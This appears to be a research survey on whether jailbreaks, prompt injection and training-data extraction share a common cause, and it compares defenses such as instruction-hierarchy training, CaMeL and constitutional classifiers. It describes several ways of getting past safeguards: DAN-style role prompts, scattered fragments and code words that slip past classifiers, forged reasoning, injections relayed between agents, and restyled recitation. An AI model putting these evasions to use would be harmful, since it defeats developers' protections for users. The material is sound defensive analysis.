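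Some extraction clearly requires a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 continued *Harry Potter* only after a general-purpose jailbreak. The second factor in those cases was a trained refusal of the same broad kind that stops a model from giving the poisonous gas recipe. Gemini's recitation filter is a different sort of obstacle, and fine-tuning the model didn't remove it. The fine-tuned model often returned an empty reply that identified the book it had been about to quote.

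The second factor can also operate without any visible safeguard, as it did in GPT-4o. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote the passages that Liu and colleagues asked for, following the summary and keeping the events in order, but in its own words. There was no refusal for a jailbreak to overcome.

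## Does training models to respect authority help against all three?

If these attacks succeed because models don't respect authority, training models to respect it should make all of them less successful. Developers have trained models this way since 2024, though mostly to build a defense rather than to test the theory. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), which reports on the company's own training, traces requests for forbidden content, attempts to obtain private information, and prompt injections to one root cause: "the model may follow the wrong instruction". The secrets in OpenAI's tests were mostly passwords and PINs in the prompt, so the claim covers jailbreaks, injections and system prompt extraction, but not necessarily the extraction of memorized text.

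### First results on GPT-3.5

Wallace and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of the instruction hierarchy and another only on ordinary tasks. The hierarchy examples included direct injections, injections in web pages and requests for the system prompt. The researchers left out jailbreaks, injections in the output of tools other than the browser, and attempts to get a password out of the system prompt.

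Resistance improved on every main test. The largest gain, 63%, was against system prompt extraction, which the training had covered. On attacks it had not covered, the gains reached 34%, and resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%. Describing the ranking in the system prompt was much less effective than training.

The jailbreak result is not good evidence for a shared cause, because the training included examples similar to jailbreaks. In some of the injection examples, a user told the model that it was now "DAN", a character without rules that many jailbreaks of the time used, and the researchers trained the model to refuse.

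They also put the test jailbreaks in the system message, the most authoritative place in the hierarchy. A model that had learned only to defer to authority would have had more reason to comply, so something else must have contributed to the gain. The trained model refused more of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it had probably learned, in part, to distrust text that looks like an attack.

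### Harmless conflicts about formatting

A cleaner test is to train only on conflicts that have nothing to do with safety. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) introduces VerIH, a dataset of 7,192 examples. In half of them, the system prompt and the user's request are compatible. In the other half, a language model has rewritten the request to conflict with the system prompt. In one example, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted sections, while the user wants a meal plan without special formatting. A short program checks the reply for highlights, and reinforcement learning rewards the model if they are there. The researchers also told the model to think about how the two prompts relate and to follow the system prompt if they conflict.

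They then tested five trained models on two collections of attacks. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests. TensorTrust comes from an online game in which players try to steal a password or get a model to grant access without one. The table shows attack success rates. "Policy" means the system prompt contained the hint and a short list of rules, including one against answering dangerous questions.

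| Model | WildJailbreak, no policy | With policy | Policy and training | TensorTrust, no policy | With policy | Policy and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 73.3% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 54.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 64.1% | 41.3% | 55.9% | 49.1% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.6% | 49.6% | 31.8% | 51.3% | 50.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 29.7% | 38.2% | 24.0% | 12.5% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
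| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 90.7% | 88.1% | 71.1% | 38.7% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

With the same policy in place, a small amount of training on headings and word counts reduced jailbreaks in all five models, by 14 to 23 percentage points. Injections fell in four of them, by 5 to 17 points. The trained models still answered at least 96% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak.

Phi-4-mini-reasoning got worse at resisting injections after training. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between refusing too much and refusing too little. The model's results on legitimate TensorTrust requests suggest a simpler version of that explanation. It handled only 33.3% of them before training, compared with 71.7% afterward. A model that often fails to follow legitimate instructions will also often fail to follow an attacker's, so this probably accounts for some of its earlier resistance.

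TensorTrust players type their attacks as the user, so the attacks are direct injections, which overlap with jailbreaks by definition. Training helped much less in the closest thing to a test of indirect injection, where instructions in a tool's output conflicted with higher-ranking ones. Qwen3-8B responded correctly 33.3% of the time before training, with the hint, and 38.7% afterward. In multi-turn conversations where the user contradicted the system prompt, the same training raised the figure from 40.6% to 84.5%. The training examples included only conflicts between system and user, and most of what the model learned did not carry over to tools.

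### Training against a live attacker

Guo and colleagues went further and trained GPT-5-Mini on attacks that another model wrote during training. Each task in their dataset, IH-Challenge, has an instruction from a high-ranking role, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a program that checks whether the reply obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. The instructions are simple, such as including the word "kiwi", replying in a certain data format or keeping a PIN secret, so a failure is probably due to the conflict between instructions rather than the difficulty of the task. The researchers excluded jailbreaks because a simple program can't reliably judge whether an answer is dangerous.

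The attacker is a model without safeguards. It writes a message for the slot, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, learns whether the attack worked, and revises it, up to a fixed number of tries. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder as training continues because its target keeps improving. Other tasks contain a harmless request that sounds forbidden, such as one for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential. GPT-5-Mini fails those tasks if it refuses.

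| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe replies, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Resistance on OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Resistance on TensorTrust, with the rules in a developer message | 76% | 91% |
| Success rate of human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |

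The last row comes from 127 paid attackers, who could revise their attempts as often as they liked. Those who broke a defense on a task shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original, but succeeded less often against the trained model. Adding a second check of each reply for violations reduced their success rate to 7.1%. The lower success rate against the trained model is good evidence that it had learned more than a list of known attacks. But the attackers worked on the same types of task as in training, such as protecting a PIN, so their results don't cover poisonous gas recipes or instructions in a stranger's email.

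The model's score on the injection test rose from 44% to 100% without any change to the system prompt. This is the best evidence so far that practice with abstract conflicts helps an agent ignore commands in tool output. But the test uses a fixed set of attacks designed to cause harmful actions, such as sending malicious emails. On CyberSecEval 2, which mixes injections with other conflicts between instructions, the model improved by only three points. A perfect score on fixed attacks is also weak evidence that the model can resist an attacker who adapts. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

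The model also learned some parts of the ranking better than others. It correctly resolved 95% of conflicts between system and user, up from 84%, and 95% of those between developer and user, up from 83%. Its accuracy on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86%. A model that had learned the general rule that higher roles win should have improved on all three.

Researchers are still refining this kind of training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to a five-level instruction hierarchy and penalizes more severe violations more heavily.

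### The policy in the system prompt

Guo and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both measured the fall in unsafe replies from 6.6% to 0.7% with a safety policy written into the system prompt, so it may not show transfer from formatting rules to dangerous requests.

An assistant normally refuses the poisonous gas request even when its input contains no rule against it. If the system prompt also contains that rule, the request conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, and the jailbreak becomes a direct injection. Hierarchy training should help in that case, even if it does nothing to protect refusals that come only from the model's weights.

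Separating the two effects requires testing both the original model and the trained model, each with and without the policy. The two studies report results for the original model both ways, but for the trained model only with the policy. If the trained model also resisted jailbreaks better when neither model had the policy, the training must have strengthened refusals in some other way. If it didn't, the training taught the model to enforce a written rule, which is useful but much less surprising.

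Without any training, the policy and hint accounted for 47% to 64% of the total fall in WildJailbreak success in the three Qwen3 models. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on realistic cases from OpenAI, with OpenAI's usage policy in the system prompt. Adding the policy and hint raised compliance with the rules from 74.3% to 86.6%, and it rose only to 89.7% after training.

On TensorTrust, by contrast, the policy and hint produced only 7% to 37% of the fall in those three models. That makes sense because the game's own system prompts already contain the rule that players are trying to break, so the general safety policy adds little.

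A policy can even make jailbreaks more likely to succeed. They succeeded against the untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 29.7% of the time without the policy and hint, and 38.2% with them. The list of rules ends with a statement that the model is above all a helpful assistant, which may have weakened the caution this newer model already had.

Guo and colleagues call their result "safety steerability", meaning that a developer can change what the model refuses by changing the written policy. This is useful because a company can revise a system prompt in minutes but can't easily retrain a model. But we can't tell from this result whether a jailbreak is a failure to respect authority when there is no written policy.

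A model given a policy still has to notice when a request breaks it. In one failure that Zheng and colleagues publish, the trained Qwen3-8B was asked to imagine, as a detective, how a suspect might have broken into some online accounts. In its reasoning, the model misdescribed its system prompt as an order to follow the user's instructions faithfully. It then judged that a hypothetical description of the break-in would be acceptable and wrote one. Being better at ranking instructions by authority wouldn't have helped, because the model never identified a conflict to resolve.

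### General caution as a rival explanation

Hierarchy training might instead make a model more suspicious of everything, which could look like an improvement if only resistance to attacks were measured. When Guo and colleagues left harmless requests that sound forbidden out of the training data, the model's average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, and its safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974. But its helpfulness score on the same safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

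Zheng and colleagues produced a more extreme case by training Qwen3-14B without letting it reason first. Jailbreaks then succeeded 0.15% of the time, but the model answered only 12.8% of harmless requests.

Caution can't explain all of the gains in the main experiments. The full version of Guo and colleagues' model stayed about as helpful on the safety tests as the original. Its score on harmless requests that only sounded forbidden rose from 79% to 100%, although it had been trained on similar requests. On a comparable TensorTrust test, it scored 90%, compared with the original's 91%. The training may still have made the model less useful in ordinary chats, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

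### Better reasoning as a rival explanation

Practice at following exact instructions could make a model more careful in general, even if it learns nothing about which instructions take priority. To check, Zheng and colleagues trained four of the models on the same number of examples without conflicting instructions. In the three Qwen3 models, this achieved about a quarter to two thirds of the full training's reduction in jailbreaks. Phi-4-mini-reasoning became more vulnerable after this training but less vulnerable after the full training. Training on conflicts therefore adds something, but a good part of the apparent transfer comes from ordinary practice at following instructions.

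Two other explanations for the gains had less support. When the researchers assigned rewards at random, Qwen3-8B resisted both kinds of attack less well than before training, so the gains don't come from reinforcement learning as such. Making the trained model reason for longer didn't significantly improve its handling of conflicts.

If a poor grasp of authority were the common cause, models with a similar grasp of it should resist attacks about equally well. Zheng and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B that can be compared, some with reinforcement learning and others by having them copy the reasoning of a larger OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. All of them had the safety policy during the attacks.

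| Version of Qwen3-8B | Correct when instructions conflict | Jailbreak success | Injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, with the hint | 46.5% | 64.1% | 49.1% |
| Reinforcement with random rewards | 41.1% | 73.8% | 61.2% |
| Reinforcement on VerIH | 63.5% | 41.3% | 32.6% |
| Reinforcement on VerIH, without the hint | 60.7% | 42.7% | 52.7% |
| Copied reasoning, few weights trained | 66.4% | 19.6% | 31.2% |
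| Copied reasoning, all weights trained | 62.4% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Copied reasoning, all weights trained, correct examples only | 65.3% | 46.2% | 51.1% |

As the authority view predicts, the two versions that handle conflicts worst are the most vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the worse of the two is also the most vulnerable to injections. The other five show no such relationship. Their conflict scores lie within six points of each other, but jailbreak success rates range from 19.6% to 46.2% and injection success rates from 31.2% to 52.7%.

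Without the hint about ranking the two prompts, the model still resisted jailbreaks almost as well, but injections succeeded about as often as they had at the start. If resisting both attacks depended on one skill, the hint should have affected both, since the model and training examples were the same.

The comparison covers only one small model and has gaps. Training all the weights also damaged the model's general knowledge, which could have affected its resistance. Copying from gpt-oss-120b may have passed on some of that model's caution as well as its handling of conflicts, which would explain the unusually low jailbreak rate in one row. If so, jailbreak resistance can improve through something other than respect for authority, which also counts against a single cause.

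### Marking the source inside the model

A different way to change the supposed cause is to build the source of each token into the numbers that represent it. In a standard model, a token starts with the same embedding whoever wrote it. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second embedding that depends on the role:

input for a token = embedding of the token + embedding of its role

The four roles are system, user, data and output. Each role has one embedding, so the role embeddings add only four lists of numbers, which are trained along with the rest of the model. This label is attached to every token, unlike a marker at the start of a message.

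The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with and without role embeddings on three sets of examples. Role embeddings raised average resistance to injections by 5 to 25 percentage points. They helped most against an attack that writes a fake reply to the user's task and then adds a new instruction, as if the conversation had moved on. Resistance to system prompt extraction rose by at least 10 points with all three sets, and resistance to the most effective of 15 extraction prompts rose by up to about 45 points.

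The researchers urge some caution about extraction. The version that protected its system prompt best was also relatively bad at following instructions. When an attack fooled it, it sometimes recited only part of the prompt, which didn't count as a successful extraction. Its poor instruction-following therefore made it look more secure than it was, as with Phi-4-mini-reasoning.

None of the training data contained harmful requests, yet with the most basic set of examples, role embeddings improved jailbreak resistance in all six categories of harm, by up to 18 points. The same model became about 10% more willing to answer harmless requests, so greater caution doesn't explain the improvement. With another set of examples, the jailbreak results barely changed, so the size of the benefit evidently depends on what else the model learns.

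*ASIDE* marks only two roles, instructions and data, and does so by rotation. The designers split each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to learn, but the model needs some further training to make use of the difference. This training used about 52,000 ordinary examples with no attacks in them. Averaged over the models, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections into text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. In the same tests, the role embeddings of the earlier paper did hardly any better than a model with ordinary markers and a prompt explaining them, which weakens the earlier results, at least for injection.

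The designers also ran a test close to the direct test of role confusion that the work with probes lacked. They planted a short request in the data given to a trained Llama 3.1 8B, then gave only that request's tokens the embeddings used for instructions. With the wording unchanged, the model followed the request 27.8% of the time, up from 14.5%. The internal mark of a token's role is clearly one cause of following requests here, but it isn't the only one, because the model still failed to follow most requests marked as instructions and followed some marked as data.

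ASIDE tested direct attacks on secrets and rules as well as indirect injection. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rotation reduced the success rate of attempts to extract a password from 65.5% to 50.5%. Its effect on violations of simple rules for games and security tasks varied by model. With the rotation, the violation rate rose from 66.0% to 78.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, hardly changed in Qwen2.5 7B, and fell from 70.9% to 65.1% in Mistral 7B.

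The main experiments didn't include jailbreaks that seek dangerous information. The design gives little reason to expect an effect on them, because the employee's request for a poisonous gas recipe really is an instruction from a user.

### The missing test of memorized text

None of these studies measured training data extraction, and a search of the literature found no other hierarchy study that did. Two of these studies came close. The policy that Zheng and colleagues put in the system prompt includes a rule against generating copyrighted content, but they didn't ask the trained models to continue a novel. One of the tasks in IH-Challenge forbids the model from outputting phone numbers, email addresses or social security numbers. The checking program flags anything in the right format, so a made-up phone number counts as a failure even though the model hasn't memorized it.

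Testing whether training a model to respect authority affects data extraction wouldn't be expensive. Zheng and colleagues trained each of their smaller models in 12 to 18 hours on four H100 chips. Researchers could start with an open assistant whose base version is also available, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested a model on the same books before and after post-training. The researchers would train one copy on conflicts between instructions and another on the same tasks without conflicts, then measure how readily each copy recites passages the base model has memorized.

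The measurement should use probabilities, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) does, because just counting successes could miss a change. If training cut the chance of an exact continuation from 1% to 0.5%, the most likely output would probably stay the same, but an attacker would need about 460 attempts instead of 230 for a 90% chance of success.

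The experiment also needs similar passages that the model can't have seen. Cooper and colleagues show why with a deliberately silly method, where they put a passage in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. The model often succeeds, but it succeeds just as often with text from outside its training data, so its success isn't evidence of memorization.

The researchers would then request the memorized passages in different ways. The table gives the expected results for two cases, one where hierarchy training only teaches a model to enforce written instructions and one where it makes the model more cautious in general.

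| Request | Enforces written instructions | More cautious in general |
|---|---|---|
| The opening of the passage, with no roles | No change | Little or no change |
| A user asks for the rest, with no rule against it | No change | Less recitation |
| A user asks for the rest, and the system prompt forbids reciting copyrighted text | Less recitation | Less recitation |
| A web page asks for the rest while the user wants a summary | Less recitation | Less recitation |
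| A user asks for a famous poem that is out of copyright, with the same rule in place | No change | Less recitation |

If the model recited less training data in the third row alone, the result would have the same problem as the jailbreak results, because the researchers would have written the conflict into the prompt themselves. A drop in the fourth row alone would show only that the model resists injections, whatever they ask for.

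The second row matters most for the idea of a common cause. Suppose post-training has taught the assistant not to recite copyrighted books, and hierarchy training makes it recite them less often even with no rule in the prompt, while it still recites the old poem. Hierarchy training would then have strengthened a rule that exists only in the weights. If the same model also resisted jailbreaks better without a written policy, that would be the first direct evidence that respect for authority connects jailbreaks and training data extraction. The first row would show whether the novel was still in the weights.

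## Which defenses stop at the boundary of one attack class?

Training a model to respect authority has made both jailbreaks and injections less successful, at least when the system prompt contains a written policy. Most other defenses were designed for a narrower target. Testing them against a second class of attack can wrongly suggest that the two classes share a cause, or that they don't.

A defense against one attack may fail against another because the attacks have different causes, or only because its designers aimed it at the first. A filter trained to spot chemistry questions won't stop a model from reciting *Harry Potter*, even if both attacks exploit the same fault. A defense can also work against both attacks without addressing a shared cause. For example, a fifty-word limit on every reply would cut off both a chemical recipe and the novel. Interpreting a result therefore requires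 knowing where the defense acts.

### A plan made before the email is opened

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which limits what a model can do if a prompt injection deceives it, but does not make the model harder to deceive. CaMeL builds on Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. One model makes the plan without seeing any untrusted text, while a second model, which has no tools, reads that text.

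Suppose the employee asks for a summary of Monday's meeting notes to be sent to a colleague named Dana. The planning model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has the second model summarize them, and sends the result to Dana. Ordinary software runs the program. If a stranger has planted an instruction in the notes to send out the company's files, the second model may try to follow it, but it can only return text, which the software stores as the summary. The program has no step that sends files, and nothing in the notes can add one.

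The stranger can still corrupt the values that pass through the plan. If the employee had asked to send the summary to whoever organized the meeting, false notes could give the stranger's address as the organizer's. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The software checks these tags against a policy before each tool call.

A model working through CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated office and travel tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended model. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections.

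The guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave each agent in a team its own copy of CaMeL. One agent read a database that contained an injection, and a coordinating agent pasted the text into its message to a third. The third agent treated that message as its user's request, so its planning model read the injection as a trusted instruction. Across five models, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with a copy for each agent. The rate fell to zero when the software made agents pass untrusted text to each other through a separate channel.

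Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of that 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed against it. But individual CaMeL reduced the completion rate on a separate set of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any.

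The loss of utility can be much larger on unfamiliar tasks. In a set of new test cases from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent's utility was only 27.5%. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and kept utility at 90%.

CaMeL's advantage is clearest when the injected text contains no instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested an agent on injected instructions and on injected false data. Without added defenses, the instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and the false data 49.1%. A strict version of CaMeL stopped all the false data attacks, while every other defense let 22.2% to 50.0% of them succeed. One filter caught about a third of the injected instructions and none of the false data. Zhang and colleagues found a similar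 gap in earlier work on web agents, where some detectors caught explicit instructions but largely missed attacks without them. The agent's model seems to have learned to ignore instructions in untrusted text but not to reject false data there, so trained resistance can fail to cover all of prompt injection.

CaMeL probably wouldn't block the request for the poisonous gas recipe. The employee is the trusted user, so the request goes straight to the planning model, and none of CaMeL's checks concern chemistry. It probably wouldn't stop a user from extracting a memorized page by asking the model to continue a novel, either. That request is also trusted, and CaMeL's tags track values supplied by people or tools, while the memorized page comes from the model's weights. These limits aren't evidence that the attacks have different causes, because CaMeL doesn't fix the cause of prompt injection either.

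### Classifiers that read the conversation

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers guard against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers generate training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a set of rules about what content is allowed. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

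In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two ways around this defense. Attackers could scatter fragments of a request through harmless text and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model answer in code words, which appeared harmless when an output classifier checked the answer without the question. These attacks make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one of these attacks and 49% under another.

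The newer system reads the question and the reply together while the model is still writing. Its first stage is a probe on the guarded model's internal state *h*, taken from all its layers:

P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and training sets *w* and *b*. The system averages the probe's scores over neighboring tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't stop a harmless reply. When the score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

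final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Only about 5.5% of ordinary traffic reaches the second stage. The pair works better than two separate classifiers because the pair's mistakes overlap less. The probe alone let only about 1.4% of recorded weapons-related jailbreaks succeed. Because the probe reads the model under attack, this is further evidence that a jailbroken model's internal state can indicate harm while the model keeps answering.

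Testers then spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the complete system. They found one attack that, on more than five of eight weapons questions, drew answers at least half as thorough as an unguarded model's. Against the older system, testers had found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts. The difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 such attacks, and if each attempt were independent, testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The gain in usability is clearer, since the new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% in the original published study.

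Expert testers outside the bounty program found jailbreaks that worked across all the questions on an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Developers also keep adding classifiers for particular attacks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak that prompted the US government's order in more than 99% of cases.

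A weapons classifier isn't trained to flag an injected email that asks for last month's sales figures, or a page of *Harry Potter* reproduced from training data. Developers could train similar classifiers for injections and copyrighted text, but they would learn little about whether the attacks share a cause from building three filters with the same method. The weapons classifier might stop an injection that asked for a nerve agent recipe, but it would do so because of what the reply contained, and it would block the same reply if a user asked for the recipe directly.

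### Blocking recited text, or never storing it

A recitation filter compares a model's output with a store of protected text and blocks long matches. The one around Gemini 2.5 Pro interrupted the extraction of *Harry Potter* until researchers changed their settings and wording. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito et al., 2022) describes a stricter filter that made exact copying impossible, but people could still get the memorized text by asking for it in a slightly different style, such as all capitals.

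Attackers exploited much the same weakness when they used code words to get past Anthropic's output classifier. In both cases, the attacker changes the form that the filter recognizes and keeps the content. Jailbreaks and training data extraction can therefore both exploit this flaw in the filters, but the flaw would exist even if the two attacks had nothing in common inside the model.

Developers can also remove repeated passages from the data before training. When Lee and colleagues did this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), the resulting models output memorized text about ten times less often. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that a passage that occurred ten times in training came out about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once, which is why removing copies can help so much.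 Removing copies is harder with a famous novel, because thousands of web pages quote different pieces of it.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It compares two training runs, one with a certain example in the data and one without it. For any outcome, such as the finished model printing someone's phone number, it requires

P(outcome with the example) ≤ *e*^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

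where ε sets how much difference one example may make, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. To achieve this, the developer limits how far any single example can move the weights in each step of training, then adds random noise. With ε = 2, the example can make the outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ.

Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. If the phone number appears in ten examples, the factor becomes *e*²⁰, or about 485 million, which is almost no limit. Differential privacy therefore works best on data without duplicates. Google pretrained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, entirely under such a guarantee, with ε = 2. Its developers detected no memorization when they prompted it with 50-token openings from the training data, but it performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

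Neither method should do much about jailbreaks or prompt injection. Differential privacy hides what only one example contains, but it lets a model learn general knowledge, such as a recipe that can be pieced together from hundreds of chemistry texts. The stranger's email isn't in the training data. The patch for repeated-word divergence is even narrower, because it blocks one way of extracting memorized text but leaves the text in the weights.

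### Removing dangerous knowledge

Jailbreaks and training data extraction both draw on what a model learned in pretraining, so a developer can limit both by leaving material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out texts about dangerous biology and pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models knew much less about dangerous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

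The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. By contrast, a few examples can undo refusals, and the memorized novels came back after fine-tuning on another author. Post-training had hidden an ability that the models in those cases still had, whereas the filtered models had little knowledge of biological threats to recover.

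Filtering training data should make both jailbreaks and training data extraction harder, but only where both attacks need the material that was removed. A model that has never seen a dangerous protocol can't recite it, and will struggle to reconstruct it for a persuasive user. The model can still recite *Harry Potter* and answer harmful questions about subjects the developer didn't filter. The two attacks may still get past an assistant's refusals in different ways.

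Filtering does not protect against the stranger's email, because an assistant needs no knowledge of biology to forward files. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could use dangerous information supplied in the input, for example by a search tool. An assistant that can search the web might therefore find much of what its developer filtered out.

### More time to reason

The defenses described so far stop only certain classes of attack because of where they act. Extra reasoning is a better candidate for a defense that works across classes, since it changes neither the data nor the tools and isn't designed for any particular attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues (2025) let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering, without training them specifically against the attacks.

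In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem despite an attacker's text meant to make it give a different answer. In another, it answered factual questions using web pages that contained injected instructions. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer.

However, more reasoning didn't reliably help against some attacks that requested harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a mathematics problem has a definite answer, while it can be unclear whether a request breaks a policy, so an attacker can look for wording that the policy seems to permit. More reasoning may then give the model more chances to justify an exception, much as Qwen3-8B did with the detective story.

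One change to the same models helped more against injected instructions than against some jailbreaks, which is some of the better evidence for separate failures. But the difference could come from how clear the right response was, rather than from the class of attack. An obviously harmful request encoded in Base64 might become easier to refuse with more thought, while an injected payment instruction on a recipe page might remain ambiguous however long the model thinks. A fairer experiment would match jailbreaks and injections for how obvious the right response is.

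Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found that they could make models reason less, and Ye and colleagues attacked later OpenAI models with forged reasoning, which exploits the format itself. The experiments didn't cover memorized text. Longer reasoning might help an assistant follow a rule against reciting books, but a base model continuing a novel has no such rule.

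### Do resistant models resist everything?

If the attacks had one cause, models that resist jailbreaks well should tend to resist injection and recitation of training data well too. Two Anthropic models allow a useful comparison. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has some safeguards lifted for a small group of trusted users. Fable's safeguards pass queries on certain topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

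The Decoder reports results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.8% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.6% against Mythos 5. Fable's additional safeguards against misuse therefore seem to have added no protection against injection, but this inference depends on whether they were active during the test. If they were, some of Fable's replies may have come from Opus 4.8, which had an attack success rate of 5.5%, and this could have hidden a small benefit.

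Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November, so outside researchers with access to both models could repeat the comparison with the safeguards on and off.

Successive models from one company provide weaker evidence, because everything about their training may have changed. The table sets out three such pairs.

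| Newer and older model | Harmful requests | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra refused 91.5% on cyber jailbreak tests, Sol 59% | Attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time on Astra, 3.77% on Sol |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests to agents less often | Opus 5.5 did as well or better on every reported test |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 | Similar overall, but Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests more reliably | Sonnet 5 was more resistant |

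OpenAI attributes the better refusals in its pair to new training techniques for robustness. But it had also worked on resistance to injection, so the second column isn't evidence that robustness to one attack class transfers to the other.

Claude Opus 5.5 is more informative because its scores moved in different directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it refused malicious requests to agents at the lowest rate of the models tested, while its injection results were similar to or better than its predecessor's. Resistance to injection therefore doesn't require a greater readiness to refuse. But Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions, which makes the contrast less clear. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5's largest improvement in agent safety was in resistance to injection, while its overall handling of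 harmful requests stayed about the same.

Independent tests have mostly compared models on one attack class at a time. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and looked for "universal" jailbreaks, defined as those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous field. In July 2026, the team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on each of four companies' models.

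| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The jailbreaks were chosen in advance, so an attacker who adapted might still have succeeded against Fable and Sol. But the gap between companies is very large, and Timm and colleagues say that developers could close much of it with methods already in public use.

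Their results also show that protection against jailbreaks can be limited to one field. Experts had found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but they found none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other fields, which included chemistry, explosives and cyberattacks, they found at least as many as before. If protection can cover biology but not chemistry, its failure to prevent file theft or the recitation of novels is weak evidence that those attacks work differently from jailbreaks.

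These results are hard to compare with the injection tests by Kurakin and colleagues, in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted far better than three open-weight models. Timm and colleagues tested an older Gemini with fixed jailbreaks, while Kurakin and colleagues used adaptive injections and switched off Google's external defenses. Any of these differences could make a model look weak in one study and strong in the other.

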